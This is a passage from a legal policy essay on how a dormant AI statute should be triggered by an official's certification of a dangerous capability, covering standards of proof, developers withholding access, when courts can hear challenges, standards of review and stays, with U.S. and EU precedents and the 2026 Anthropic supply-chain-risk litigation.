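Classified tests, such as the NSA's, should have a public passing score and secret questions. Because outsiders could not repeat such a test, a second laboratory with security clearance should repeat it before the official signs the certification. An unclassified test of the same ability would also help. If the model passed the classified test but failed the unclassified one, the official should have to explain why the classified result deserved more weight.

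### How sure the official should be

A statute that says only "if the secretary finds" does not specify how strong the evidence must be. Lawyers can choose from several standards. In most U.S. civil cases, a fact is proved if it is more likely than not to be true. For some serious matters, courts require "clear and convincing" evidence, which must show that the fact is highly probable.

AI companies have used a weaker standard. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, after more tests, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model had reached that level. The August evidence would have been enough under a statute that takes effect when an official "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, but if the statute required the ability to be more likely than not, the official would probably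 have had to wait for the September evidence.

The table applies each standard to three possible findings, using only the range and the laboratory trial as evidence.

| Standard | GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a hardened, undefended network from inside | GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-defended company from outside | Mid-2025 models gave novices a 10 percent chance of finishing the core laboratory tasks |
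|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot rule it out | Met | Met | Met |
| More likely than not | Met | Open to argument | Not met |
| Clear and convincing | Met | Not met | Not met |

The first row shows the flaw in the "cannot rule it out" standard, which is met in every column and is easier to meet the less anyone tests. An official who wanted the law to take effect could order a weak test and then certify that the result was inconclusive. A company can sensibly adopt this standard for its own models, since it bears most of the burden of being too careful. Applied to a whole industry, the standard would allow the law to take effect merely because nobody knew whether the threshold had been crossed.

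The right standard of proof depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that leaving the law dormant when a model is dangerous would do nine times as much harm as starting the law needlessly. Then it makes sense to start the law whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 10, the point at which the expected harms are equal. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 2, which is the ordinary civil standard. Deciding how to weigh the two harms is a judgement about how much risk to accept, so the legislature should make it and write the resulting standard into the law.

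In most cases "more likely than not" is a sensible standard for imposing the full set of duties. Meeting the lower standard could still trigger a few cheap and urgent ones, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, for a fixed period while laboratories run better tests. That period would have lasted only a few weeks in the Astra case. It could last much longer for biology, because a trial like that of Hong and colleagues takes months. The temporary duties should therefore expire unless the official reports new evidence.

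### When a developer withholds access

The official should normally have to prove that the threshold has been crossed, because the certificate changes everyone's legal duties. But a developer could then defeat the law by refusing to let anyone test its model. A statute can prevent this by splitting the burden of proof. The developer would have to produce the evidence (the burden of production), since it has the model and the records, while the official would still have to show that the evidence meets the standard (the burden of persuasion).

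If the developer still refuses access, the legislature could fine it, but a very large company may prefer to pay. A better approach is for the law to presume that the model has crossed the threshold until the developer provides access and the tests show otherwise. The EU's AI Act already uses a presumption for models above its compute threshold. Withholding access is a better ground for a presumption than compute, because the developer can provide access at any time.

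However, the presumption should apply only to the developer that refused. If it triggered the whole law, one company's refusal would impose duties on all its competitors, including those that had opened their models to testers and passed. A developer that could bear the new duties more easily than its rivals might refuse in order to trigger them. For everyone else, the law should take effect only when the official has evidence that an actual model has crossed the threshold. That evidence might come from a competitor's model of similar strength, from leaked or published results, or from the behaviour of the withheld model once customers are using it.

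Partial access is likely to cause more disputes than outright refusal. A developer could hand over an older checkpoint, leave the safeguards on, allow too few tokens or delay access until the week before release. The official's request should therefore specify the model version, the token budget, the internal test results to be shared and the deadline, and the presumption should begin if the developer fails to meet any of these terms without good reason. It should not begin if the government caused the delay, or if the developer gave full access and the tests were inconclusive. In the second case, the developer has done all it can, so the official should have to find better evidence or leave the law dormant.

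## When a developer can challenge a certification in court

In the United States, whether a federal court will hear a challenge from a developer bound by a certification depends mostly on when the developer sues.

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring all frontier developers to guard their model weights and publish risk reports once the commerce secretary certifies that some model has completed eight of ten listed tasks. Larch, a hypothetical developer, thinks the law is unconstitutional. When a rival's model passes the test, Larch also thinks the laboratory scored the model wrongly.

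For a court to hear its challenge, Larch must satisfy two rules. *Standing* requires that the defendant has caused Larch an injury, or is about to, and that a court could remedy it. *Ripeness* requires the dispute to be ready for a judge. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to ask whether the issues are fit to decide now and how much hardship a delay would cause.

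### While the law is dormant

If Larch sued the day after Congress passed the law, it would very probably lose, because it doesn't have to do anything yet and there may never be a model that passes the test. Texas had the same difficulty in *Texas v. United States* (1998), when it wanted a ruling that it could appoint outside managers for failing school districts without federal approval under the Voting Rights Act. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously declined to answer, because the claim rested on events that might never occur. Texas would appoint managers only after trying milder sanctions, and the Court noted that the state could not name a district where it was likely to appoint one.

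The closest decided case on a conditional statute is *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), in which two utilities challenged two provisions of California law. Under the first, California stopped approving new nuclear plants in 1976 until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven method of permanently disposing of nuclear waste. The second required the commission to find, plant by plant, that there would be enough room to store spent fuel in the meantime. The U.S. Supreme Court heard the challenge to the moratorium and upheld the moratorium. It refused to consider the storage provision because nobody could know whether the commission would ever find a plant's storage inadequate.

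The challenge to the moratorium was ripe because the moratorium was already affecting expensive decisions. A nuclear plant took 12 to 14 years to plan, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million before giving notice that it would apply to build one. Unlike a dormant AI law, the moratorium restricted the utilities from the first day, and the commission's finding would have lifted the restriction. Larch is free until the secretary makes a finding, so its position is closer to that of the utilities under the storage clause.

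Larch could not get around this by spending money on preparations. When drug makers challenged the health secretary's 2020 certification on Canadian medicines, executives at twelve companies described the preparations they had already made. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that these might be sensible, but held that they did not count toward standing unless the harm itself was likely enough. Otherwise, it wrote, anyone with a reasonable fear could "buy standing via self-inflicted expenditures".

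A backstop date would make it much easier for Larch to sue before certification. The same court explained that even a distant harm can be enough to support a lawsuit if a judge can tell when and how it will happen, and a backstop sets the date. TikTok challenged the 2024 law against it two weeks after enactment, more than eight months before the ban was due to start, and the courts heard the case. A legislature that adds a backstop should therefore expect a lawsuit long before any certification.

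Larch might also challenge a duty that applies from the start, such as giving testers access to its models, but it would probably have to wait until the testers asked for access. On the day it decided *Abbott*, the Supreme Court rejected as premature a challenge to a rule that made manufacturers of colour additives open their plants, processes and formulas to inspectors. No inspector had yet demanded access, and a company that refused risked only a suspension of certification services, which it could then contest. If refusing access to an AI model carried a large daily fine, Larch would have a stronger argument for an early hearing.

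### When the secretary proposes to certify

If the laboratory reports a pass and the secretary publishes a draft certificate for comment, Larch still has to wait to sue. The Administrative Procedure Act generally allows suits only over *final agency action*, meaning a finished decision with legal consequences. In the nuclear case, a committee had drafted a report recommending storage requirements. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the report little weight because it expressed the views of two of the five commissioners and the full commission had not adopted it.

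The laboratory's report would not be final either. In *Abbott*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished a rule that an entire industry must obey from an official's finding, in an older case, of probable cause to believe that a product's label was misleading. That finding had "no effect in and of itself", and the company could contest it when the government went to court to seize the product.

A drafter can accidentally make it unclear which action a developer can challenge. If a law takes effect 30 days after the laboratory's report unless the secretary objects, the secretary can trigger it by doing nothing, and Larch will have no signed decision to challenge. The statute should provide that the report becomes the secretary's final action when the 30 days end.

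Larch should submit its objections and its own test results in writing during the comment period, because judges often refuse to consider a point that nobody raised with the agency.

### Once the secretary signs

The certificate gives Larch its best opportunity for *pre-enforcement review*, in which a court examines a law or certification before anyone has paid a penalty under it. The main authority is *Abbott*. The Food and Drug Administration had ordered drug companies to print a medicine's generic name every time its brand name appeared on a label or in an advertisement. Thirty-seven manufacturers and an industry association sued, arguing that the statute did not authorise the "every time" requirement.

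The U.S. Supreme Court let them sue at once because the question was purely legal, the rule was final, and waiting would have harmed the companies. They could destroy their printed stock and pay for new labels, or carry on and risk prosecution in a business that depends on public trust. Larch faces much the same choice after certification. It can rebuild its security and publish reports that it can never make secret again, or refuse and risk a fine.

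The certificate in the drug-import case did not put anyone in that position, because imports still needed further approvals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that the agency could reject even a plan that met every requirement, and that nobody knew which companies' drugs a state would import. An AI law whose duties apply directly to developers is easier to challenge on the day the official signs the certification.

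To challenge the statute itself, Larch could rely on *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). Ohio had made it a crime to lie about a candidate's voting record. An anti-abortion group said that Representative Steve Driehaus had voted for "taxpayer-funded abortion". He complained to the state elections commission, where a panel found probable cause by two votes to one. He then lost the election and withdrew the complaint, but the group wanted to make similar statements about other candidates.

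The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously allowed the group's suit. The group only had to show that it planned to do something in which it had an arguable constitutional interest, that the law arguably prohibited it, and that enforcement was a credible threat. It did not have to admit that its statements were lies. Larch could likewise argue that the duty to publish risk reports violates its freedom of speech, without first refusing to publish one. The Court also doubted whether judges may still turn away a case as unripe once the plaintiff has shown a sufficient injury, which makes early suits somewhat easier.

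### When enforcement begins

If the government seeks a penalty, Larch certainly has a dispute that a court can hear, and it can normally argue in its defense that the certificate is invalid. But this is the riskiest time to test the certificate, because if the court upholds it, Larch may owe a penalty for every day it failed to comply.

A company that waits for a state to act may also lose its choice of court. Federal judges usually do not hear a dispute while a state enforcement proceeding is under way. The Susan B. Anthony List's federal case, for example, was on hold until the Ohio commission had finished.

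### Whom to sue

A developer can most easily challenge a certification signed by a department head, because that certificate is final agency action. If the president signs instead, the case is harder, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president. A court may also be unable to review the department head's part in the decision. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts had lost a seat in the House of Representatives and challenged how the commerce secretary had counted Americans overseas. The Supreme Court held that the secretary's report was not final agency action, because the president could still change the figures.

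*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) extended this to military bases. A commission recommended closing the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, and the president approved its list. The Court would not review either step under the Administrative Procedure Act, and it added that accusing the president of misusing discretion granted by statute does not raise a constitutional claim. If an AI law has a secretary report and the president certify, courts might likewise be unable to review either step under the Act. Larch could still sue the officials who enforce the law's duties, as importers did when they defeated President Trump's tariffs. But such a suit is strongest when the president had no power to act at all, and much weaker when the complaint is that he misjudged the evidence.

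States are generally immune from suit in federal court, but under *Ex parte Young* (1908) a company can ask a federal judge to stop a state official from enforcing an unconstitutional law. Larch could use this for a free-speech claim but not for a claim that the official misread the test results, because federal courts cannot order state officials to obey state law. Larch would have to bring that second claim in state court, where opponents of North Dakota's abortion ban successfully challenged its premature certification in 2022.

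A suit under *Young* must also be against an official who enforces the law. Texas's 2021 ban on abortion after about six weeks left enforcement to private citizens, who could sue for at least $10,000. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court held that clinics could not sue the state's judges, court clerks or attorney general to block the ban. The Court let a claim against medical licensing officials continue, but the Texas Supreme Court then ruled that those officials could not enforce the ban.

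If a state AI law relied only on private lawsuits, Larch might have to wait until somebody sued it before it could bring a challenge, because an official who certifies the event but has no role in enforcement might not be a suitable defendant. This problem is avoided if a public official can enforce the law too. Allowing private enforcement as well can strengthen an early challenge. In the Ohio case, the threat of enforcement was more credible because any person, including a political opponent, could file a complaint.

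### Sending every challenge to one court

Without special rules, developers could challenge one certificate in several district courts and get conflicting answers. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows how complicated litigation in more than one court can become. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. According to its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) had to contest one designation in the federal appeals court in Washington and the other in a California district court. The California judge blocked the second designation on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court refused to pause the first but agreed to hear the case quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that in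 September the government was still arguing that Anthropic's win in California did not affect the other designation.

Congress can prevent this by naming one court for every challenge. It should do so expressly, because courts do not always infer such a limit. In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a mine operator had to take its claim to a special commission and then an appeals court, although the statute did not explicitly bar the claim from district court. But in *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), the Court let a maker of police equipment go straight to a district court with a claim that the Federal Trade Commission's structure was unconstitutional. The company objected to facing an unlawful proceeding at all, and a later appeal could not undo that. Larch might try the same route if it thought the certifying official was unlawfully appointed, unless the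 statute clearly sent constitutional claims to the named court too.

A clause that tries to exclude the courts needs even more careful drafting. One of the supply-chain statutes bars review of action taken "under such authority" when the government limits disclosure of its decision. A commentary in Lawfare argues that these words might protect only the decision to keep information secret, leaving the designation itself open to challenge. A state legislature has even less control, because it can choose which of its own courts hears a challenge but cannot keep federal constitutional claims out of federal court.

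### Deadlines, and defendants who missed them

Congress can also set a deadline for challenges. The supply-chain law that Anthropic used in Washington allows 60 days from notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic petitioned on 9 March 2026, but says it did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March. If the 60 days had run from the date on that document, the company would have lost 16 of them before receiving it. For an activation, the period should run from publication of the certificate and the evidence behind it.

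The deadline for suing should never run from the enactment of a dormant law. The TikTok law allowed 165 days from enactment for challenges to the statute, which worked because the ban had a fixed date. Under a dormant law, a court would dismiss a developer's suit as premature if it sued before the certification, and as late if it waited until afterward.

The harshest form of deadline also stops a company from arguing in its defence that the government's decision was invalid. During the Second World War, sellers had 60 days to protest against a federal price limit, and if the protest failed, they could challenge the limit only in a special court. Albert Yakus, who had not protested, was prosecuted for selling beef above the limit and could not argue at his trial that it was invalid. The Supreme Court upheld this restriction in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), partly because the wartime procedure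 had given him a reasonable opportunity to object. The law also allowed later protests on grounds that arose after the 60 days.

Courts will not assume that Congress wants this result. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a judge in a civil enforcement case normally decides independently whether the agency read the statute correctly, unless Congress has expressly ruled that out. A drafter who wants to bar late defences must therefore write the bar into the law, and should make it narrow enough to be fair. A company like Larch may not exist when the secretary signs, or may learn two years later that somebody had given the model the answers. The law could let it ask the secretary to withdraw the certificate and appeal if the secretary refuses. I would not apply the bar to criminal cases, because a conviction that rests on an untested certificate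 is hard to justify outside a war.

### The argument over a built-in window

Without a set window for challenges, the usual six-year deadline for suing a federal agency would apply. Under *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024), that period starts only when the agency's action injures the particular plaintiff, so a developer founded in 2035 could challenge a certificate from 2028. By then the tested model might be gone and the laboratory's staff might have left. A window brings the objections together while the evidence is fresh, so that one court can decide them on one record. It also gives companies a way to challenge the certificate without breaking the law.

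Justice Fortas made the best case against early suits in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gardner v. Toilet Goods Assn.*, a companion to *Abbott*. He warned that such suits would be "richly rewarded by delay". The agency published its labelling rule in June 1963, the drug companies sued that September, and the rule was still not in force when the Court ruled in 1967. A four-year delay would badly weaken an AI law, because developers might replace the tested model several times before the case ended. Justice Harlan, writing for the majority in *Abbott*, replied that a single suit by nearly the whole industry should speed enforcement. If the government won, most of the industry would be bound, and if it lost, it could quickly correct the rule. He added that filing a suit does not by itself suspend a rule.

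Both had a point, but the choice of court and the timetable matter more than either acknowledged. Fortas objected particularly to letting any single district judge stop a national programme, and noted that Congress had sent challenges to certain food and drug rules to the appeals courts for that reason. The TikTok law sent every challenge to an appeals court, and the Supreme Court ruled less than nine months after the law was enacted. A filing deadline can also produce unnecessary suits, because a company that would willingly have complied may sue to protect its rights. Small developers without lawyers may miss the deadline.

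On balance, a conditional AI law should set a deadline of about 60 days for disputing whether the event happened and whether the official followed the procedure, because the answers to these questions are the same for every company. Larch should still be able to argue later that a particular duty violates its constitutional rights, since it may not know how the duty works until the government applies it.

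### The European route

Existing EU law gives a company only two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision (Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union). If the decision appears in the Official Journal, the two months begin 14 days after publication and are extended by ten days under the court's rules.

A developer would have almost no chance of challenging a dormant EU law directly. It would have to show *individual concern*, meaning that the law affects it because of something that sets it apart from everyone else, almost as if the law had named it. Belonging to an industry that the law regulates is not enough. It would also be too early to challenge a draft decision, because the court does not normally review preparatory steps.

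Once the Commission adopts its decision, a company that the decision designates by name can sue. A company could also challenge a general activation, such as the decision on technical standards that the Commission proposed in 2025, without showing individual concern if the decision affected it directly and required no further implementing measures. That decision would probably have qualified, because the high-risk duties would have followed automatically. Member states, the Council and the Parliament can sue without showing that a decision affects them, so a government that thought the Commission had acted too soon could have challenged that decision.

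A company that misses the deadline can sometimes challenge the decision later, when a national authority enforces it, by asking the national court to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice. But in *TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf* (1994), the Court of Justice refused this to a company that had known of a decision and could "without any doubt" have challenged it in time. That rule is fairer than the one applied to Yakus, because a company loses its later defence only if it clearly had the right to sue earlier.

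## What a court examines and what happens in the meantime

If Larch sues in time and in the right court, it might argue that the secretary misread the statute, that the model never passed the test, or that the secretary had decided to certify before seeing any results. U.S. federal judges examine some of these arguments much more closely than others.

### Meaning, evidence and motive

Suppose the statute requires a model to complete eight of ten tasks "without human assistance". During the eighth task, the laboratory's computer crashes and a tester restarts it.

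Whether a restart counts as "assistance" depends on the statute's meaning, which the judge decides independently. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended 40 years of deference to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. A judge may find the secretary's reading helpful but must choose the best one. Congress can still expressly give an official the power to define a term, and the judge then mainly checks that the definition stays within the limits Congress set. A drafter who expects tests to change could give the secretary this power over "assistance", but should require the secretary to publish the definition before the test so that nobody can tailor it to the result.

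Judges defer to agencies on technical questions such as whether the restart affected the score. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful. Nobody could prove this, but the Supreme Court unanimously accepted the assumption because the commission had considered the uncertainty and was making a prediction within its expertise. The Court held that a court reviewing such a scientific finding must generally be "at its most deferential". It repeated this in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), when it upheld the environmental review of a railway for Utah oil.

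Even a deferential judge will set a finding aside if the official ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. If the laboratory's log showed that the tester had typed in a missing password, and the certificate did not mention it, Larch would probably win. The secretary should therefore respond in writing to any evidence against the finding, because judges defer to a technical judgement only if they can see that someone made one.

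A court can set aside a finding that the evidence would otherwise support if the official's stated reason for it was not the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a question about citizenship to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and his staff had looked for a department that would request it. The Supreme Court held that the evidence could have justified the question, but it sent the decision back by five votes to four because the stated reason was contrived.

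A secretary responsible for AI who promised to "shut the industry down" and then demanded a certificate by Friday would have the same problem, even if a model had passed the test. Motive would matter much less if the statute required the secretary to certify once the laboratory reported eight completed tasks, because the secretary would have no decision to justify.

### The Voting Rights Act's bar on review

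A legislature may choose to forbid all this court review, as Congress did in the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Southern states had used literacy tests and similar devices to keep Black citizens from voting, and when a court struck one down, officials often replaced it with another. Congress therefore wrote a formula covering any state or county that had used such a test on 1 November 1964 and where fewer than half the adults were registered on that date or fewer than half voted in that month's presidential election.

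The attorney general made the finding about tests, and the director of the census made the one about numbers. Under the Act, these findings took effect on publication and were not "reviewable in any court". A covered state had to suspend its tests and get federal approval before it changed any voting rule. The law was already in force, so the findings determined which states it covered rather than bringing it into effect.

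President Johnson signed the Act on 6 August 1965, and the next day the two officials' findings brought South Carolina and six other whole states under it. South Carolina challenged the Act directly in the Supreme Court, which upheld both the formula and the bar in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966). Chief Justice Warren wrote that the findings consisted of "objective statistical determinations" and a routine reading of state laws, and that anyone was unlikely to dispute them. He added that a state could sue to leave the list by proving that it had not used a test to discriminate in the previous five years. Alaska left the list this way in 1966.

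The bar applied even when officials misread the law. In 1975 Congress extended the formula to places that had held English-only elections despite having a sizeable minority who spoke another language. Texas was about to come under it, and Governor Dolph Briscoe argued that the officials had misread the new wording. The appeals court in Washington thought judges could at least decide what the statute meant. In *Briscoe v. Bell* (1977), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that they could not, so Texas's only remedy was the suit to leave the list.

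These cases are the strongest precedent for an AI certificate that no court can review. Warren's reasons would support a bar on disputes over whether the laboratory's published report gives a score of eight, which anyone can check, but they offer little support for a bar on disputes over how the laboratory scored the model, where experts may disagree. A law with such a bar would also need a way to exempt individual developers. It could, for example, exempt a developer whose best model fails a much easier version of the test, because it is so difficult to prove that a strong model lacks an ability.

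Even a complete bar on court review protects only the official's finding, and a court can still strike down the formula behind it. Congress wrote the Voting Rights Act's formula to last five years. It renewed the formula with figures from 1968 and then 1972, but in 1982 and 2006 it extended the Act for 25 years at a time without updating them. By 2004, 76 percent of Black adults in Mississippi had registered to vote, up from less than 7 percent in the mid-1960s. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula 5–4 because it singled out states on the basis of "40-year-old facts". Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that the figures had improved because the law worked, and compared the ruling to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. Congress has not passed a new formula, so hardly any place now needs federal approval for its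 voting rules.

A developer could cite *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), a case about rent control in Washington after the First World War. Justice Holmes wrote that a law that depends on an emergency or some other state of facts may stop operating if the facts change, and the Court sent the case back for evidence on whether the housing emergency had ended. This precedent would suit a developer better than *Shelby County*, where the argument relied on the equal standing of the states. The *Chastleton* argument is still available, though courts rarely strike down business regulation on this ground today.

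AI thresholds become outdated far sooner than voting figures. The threshold of 10^26 training operations dates from 2023, and by Anthropic's account it missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Those models were far more capable than anything from 2023, but the threshold missed them because developers had learned to get more ability out of the same amount of computing. A capability test can also become outdated in the other direction. Once companies have fixed the weaknesses that a hacking test exploits, a model that passes it may no longer pose much danger. The legislature should therefore make the threshold expire after a short period, perhaps three years, and require the laboratory to report before then on whether the test still measures a real danger. The rest of the law should stay in force when the threshold expires, because Congress has shown how long a replacement can take.

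### Evidence that the company cannot see

If a certificate relies on a classified test, the developer may have to answer evidence it has never seen. The leading case is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind-farm projects in Oregon, some close to airspace the Navy used. President Obama ordered it to sell them on national security grounds, under a statute that exempted his decision from judicial review. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, still heard Ralls's constitutional challenge to the procedure, because the statute did not clearly exclude such claims. It held that the government should have told Ralls the reasons for the order, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but that the government could withhold the classified evidence.

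The same court applied a similar rule in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Defense Department had labelled a "Chinese military company". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the appeals court required notice and a chance to reply before the label took effect, unless the government could show a particular need to act quickly. Because the error was only procedural, the appeals court left the label in place and sent the case back to the department. An AI developer could likewise win its argument about notice but remain bound by the certificate while the secretary repeats the procedure.

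In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the government filed classified material that TikTok's lawyers could not read. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law on the public record alone, and Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns". A secretary should likewise give enough public evidence for the certificate to stand without the classified part. An unclassified test of the same ability would work well, and the developer could try to repeat it.

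### Two rulings on Anthropic

The Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is the best recent example of how courts review an official finding against an AI company. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow them to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company under two statutes on 3 March 2026. Two federal courts then reviewed almost the same facts and reached opposite results less than a month apart.

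The two statutes differ by a few words. The one before the California court concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that these words describe covert attacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly over a contract. The one before the D.C. Circuit concerns the risk that "any person" may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, Judge Gregory Katsas and one colleague held that Anthropic's restrictions on Claude fell within that definition. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions but thought that the statute before them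 did not require a bad motive.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously", according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Her reading is stronger, because under the majority's reading the list of hostile acts adds almost nothing. The article points out that the government could now treat a software company as a risk because the company can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. A drafter of an AI law should avoid ending a definition with a catch-all such as "or otherwise", because a court may read it to cover ordinary business.

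The decision also shows that *Loper Bright* may give a company less protection when national security is at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court resolved ambiguity in the government's favour for that reason.

The reading of the statute largely determined which facts mattered. The department's justification was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot reach a model once the model is running on the department's systems, and that the department tests each new version before using it. The government dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, but Judge Lin found no basis for suspecting that.

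The appeals court relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped the model from doing some tasks for government users, and on a recent disagreement about an overseas operation. It did not need to find that anyone was a saboteur. Judge Lin had considered similar incidents and given them little weight. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Anthropic's chief executive had also told the department that the company had no objection to the overseas operation.

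The courts also disagreed about motive. Hegseth announced on Friday 27 February that he was ordering the designation. The memo was dated the following Monday, and he signed the formal decision on Tuesday. The memo's author, Emil Michael, was also negotiating the contract, and on Wednesday he wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Judge Lin cited the census case and concluded that the official reasons were a pretext and that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential.

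Judge Lin also found serious procedural errors. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, the under secretary for research, wrote it. Nobody had explained why milder measures would not work. Lin refused to treat these errors as harmless, since Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information. In the other case, according to Anthropic's rehearing petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority held that hearing from the company first would not have affected the secretary's decision. That reasoning favours an official who has already made up his mind. An AI law can prevent this by voiding a certificate if the official skips a listed step, such as the independent test or the comment period.

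Anthropic filed its petition for rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed it on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the ban upheld in Washington remains in force despite Anthropic's victory in California, since the government had to win only once, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) observes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

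Judges would probably give an official less freedom to activate an AI law than Hegseth received in Washington. Hegseth's department was choosing its own supplier during a war, while activating the law would impose duties on companies that may sell nothing to the government. The department also had to predict how Anthropic would behave, whereas a secretary who certifies a test result has to establish only what a model has already done, which a judge can check more easily.

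### Who bears the risk of error while the case runs

Anthropic's case in Washington took 200 days from petition to ruling, even though the court had agreed to expedite it. Developers can release several stronger models in that time, so it matters a great deal whether a certificate remains in force during the case. A *stay*, a court order that suspends a law or decision during a case, may leave the public unprotected even though the certificate was valid, but without one developers may pay to comply with an invalid certificate.

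Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a federal judge weighs four things: how likely the challenger is to win, whether it would suffer harm that nobody could later repair, how much a stay would hurt others, and the public interest. The last two merge when the government is the opponent. In 1986 the appeals judge Richard Posner reduced a similar test for injunctions to a formula. Applied to a certificate, a judge should grant a stay if

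*p* × (harm from complying) > (1 − *p*) × (harm from waiting),

where *p* is the chance that the certificate is invalid. Suppose that *p* is 30 percent and that compliance during the case would cost the industry $200 million. The left side is $60 million, so a stay makes sense only if the harm from waiting is below about $86 million. Judges seldom calculate like this, partly because nobody can put a reliable price on a small chance of a catastrophe. But the formula shows why a judge might refuse a stay to a developer with a fairly strong case.

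The two courts in Anthropic's dispute put the risk on different parties. In April the D.C. Circuit refused a stay without deciding who was likely to win. It accepted that Anthropic would lose money it could never recover, but considered this a "relatively contained" risk to one company, whereas a stay would have put judges in charge of how the military obtained AI during a war. In California, the government was under an injunction from March onwards. Judge Lin later refused to pause her final order for even seven days, because in five months the government had not identified any harm from the injunction.

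The government also suggested in Washington that the statute gave the court no power to grant a stay, and the court did not decide the question. A drafter should specify in the text whether a court has that power.

One option is *automatic suspension*, in which filing a lawsuit stops the decision from taking effect. This is the general rule in German administrative law, although an official can order immediate enforcement when the public interest requires it. American drug law has a narrower version. If a brand-name manufacturer sues promptly over a patent, regulators normally cannot give final approval to the generic rival for up to 30 months while the case continues. That gives the manufacturer a reason to sue even on a weak patent. Automatic suspension in an AI law would give developers a similar reason to sue, and one developer's lawsuit could delay the duties for the whole industry.

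Under California's November 2026 proposal for emergency shutdowns, by contrast, the order would bind the developer at once, and the developer could ask a judge for a *temporary restraining order*, a short-term order that a court can issue within days or even hours. Immediate effect is the right choice when a model may be causing a disaster, because losing some days of business to a mistaken shutdown is less serious than the deaths a mistaken delay could cause. A shutdown would still be a heavy burden on a small company with only one product, so the court should have to hear the request within a day or two.

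It fits an activation less well, because the duties may last for years and a judge cannot properly assess a laboratory's test in a few days. A better rule would start most duties 60 days after the certificate is published, whether or not anyone has sued, and require the court to rule within a fixed time. During those 60 days a developer could ask for an ordinary stay, and would bear the burden of justifying it.

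The duties also differ in how easily a court can undo them. If Larch wins its challenge, it will have lost some money on tightening the security around its model weights, but it can't take back a risk report it has already published. The law could therefore apply the security duty immediately and, until the judge rules on a developer's challenge, let the developer submit its report confidentially to the court or the secretary.

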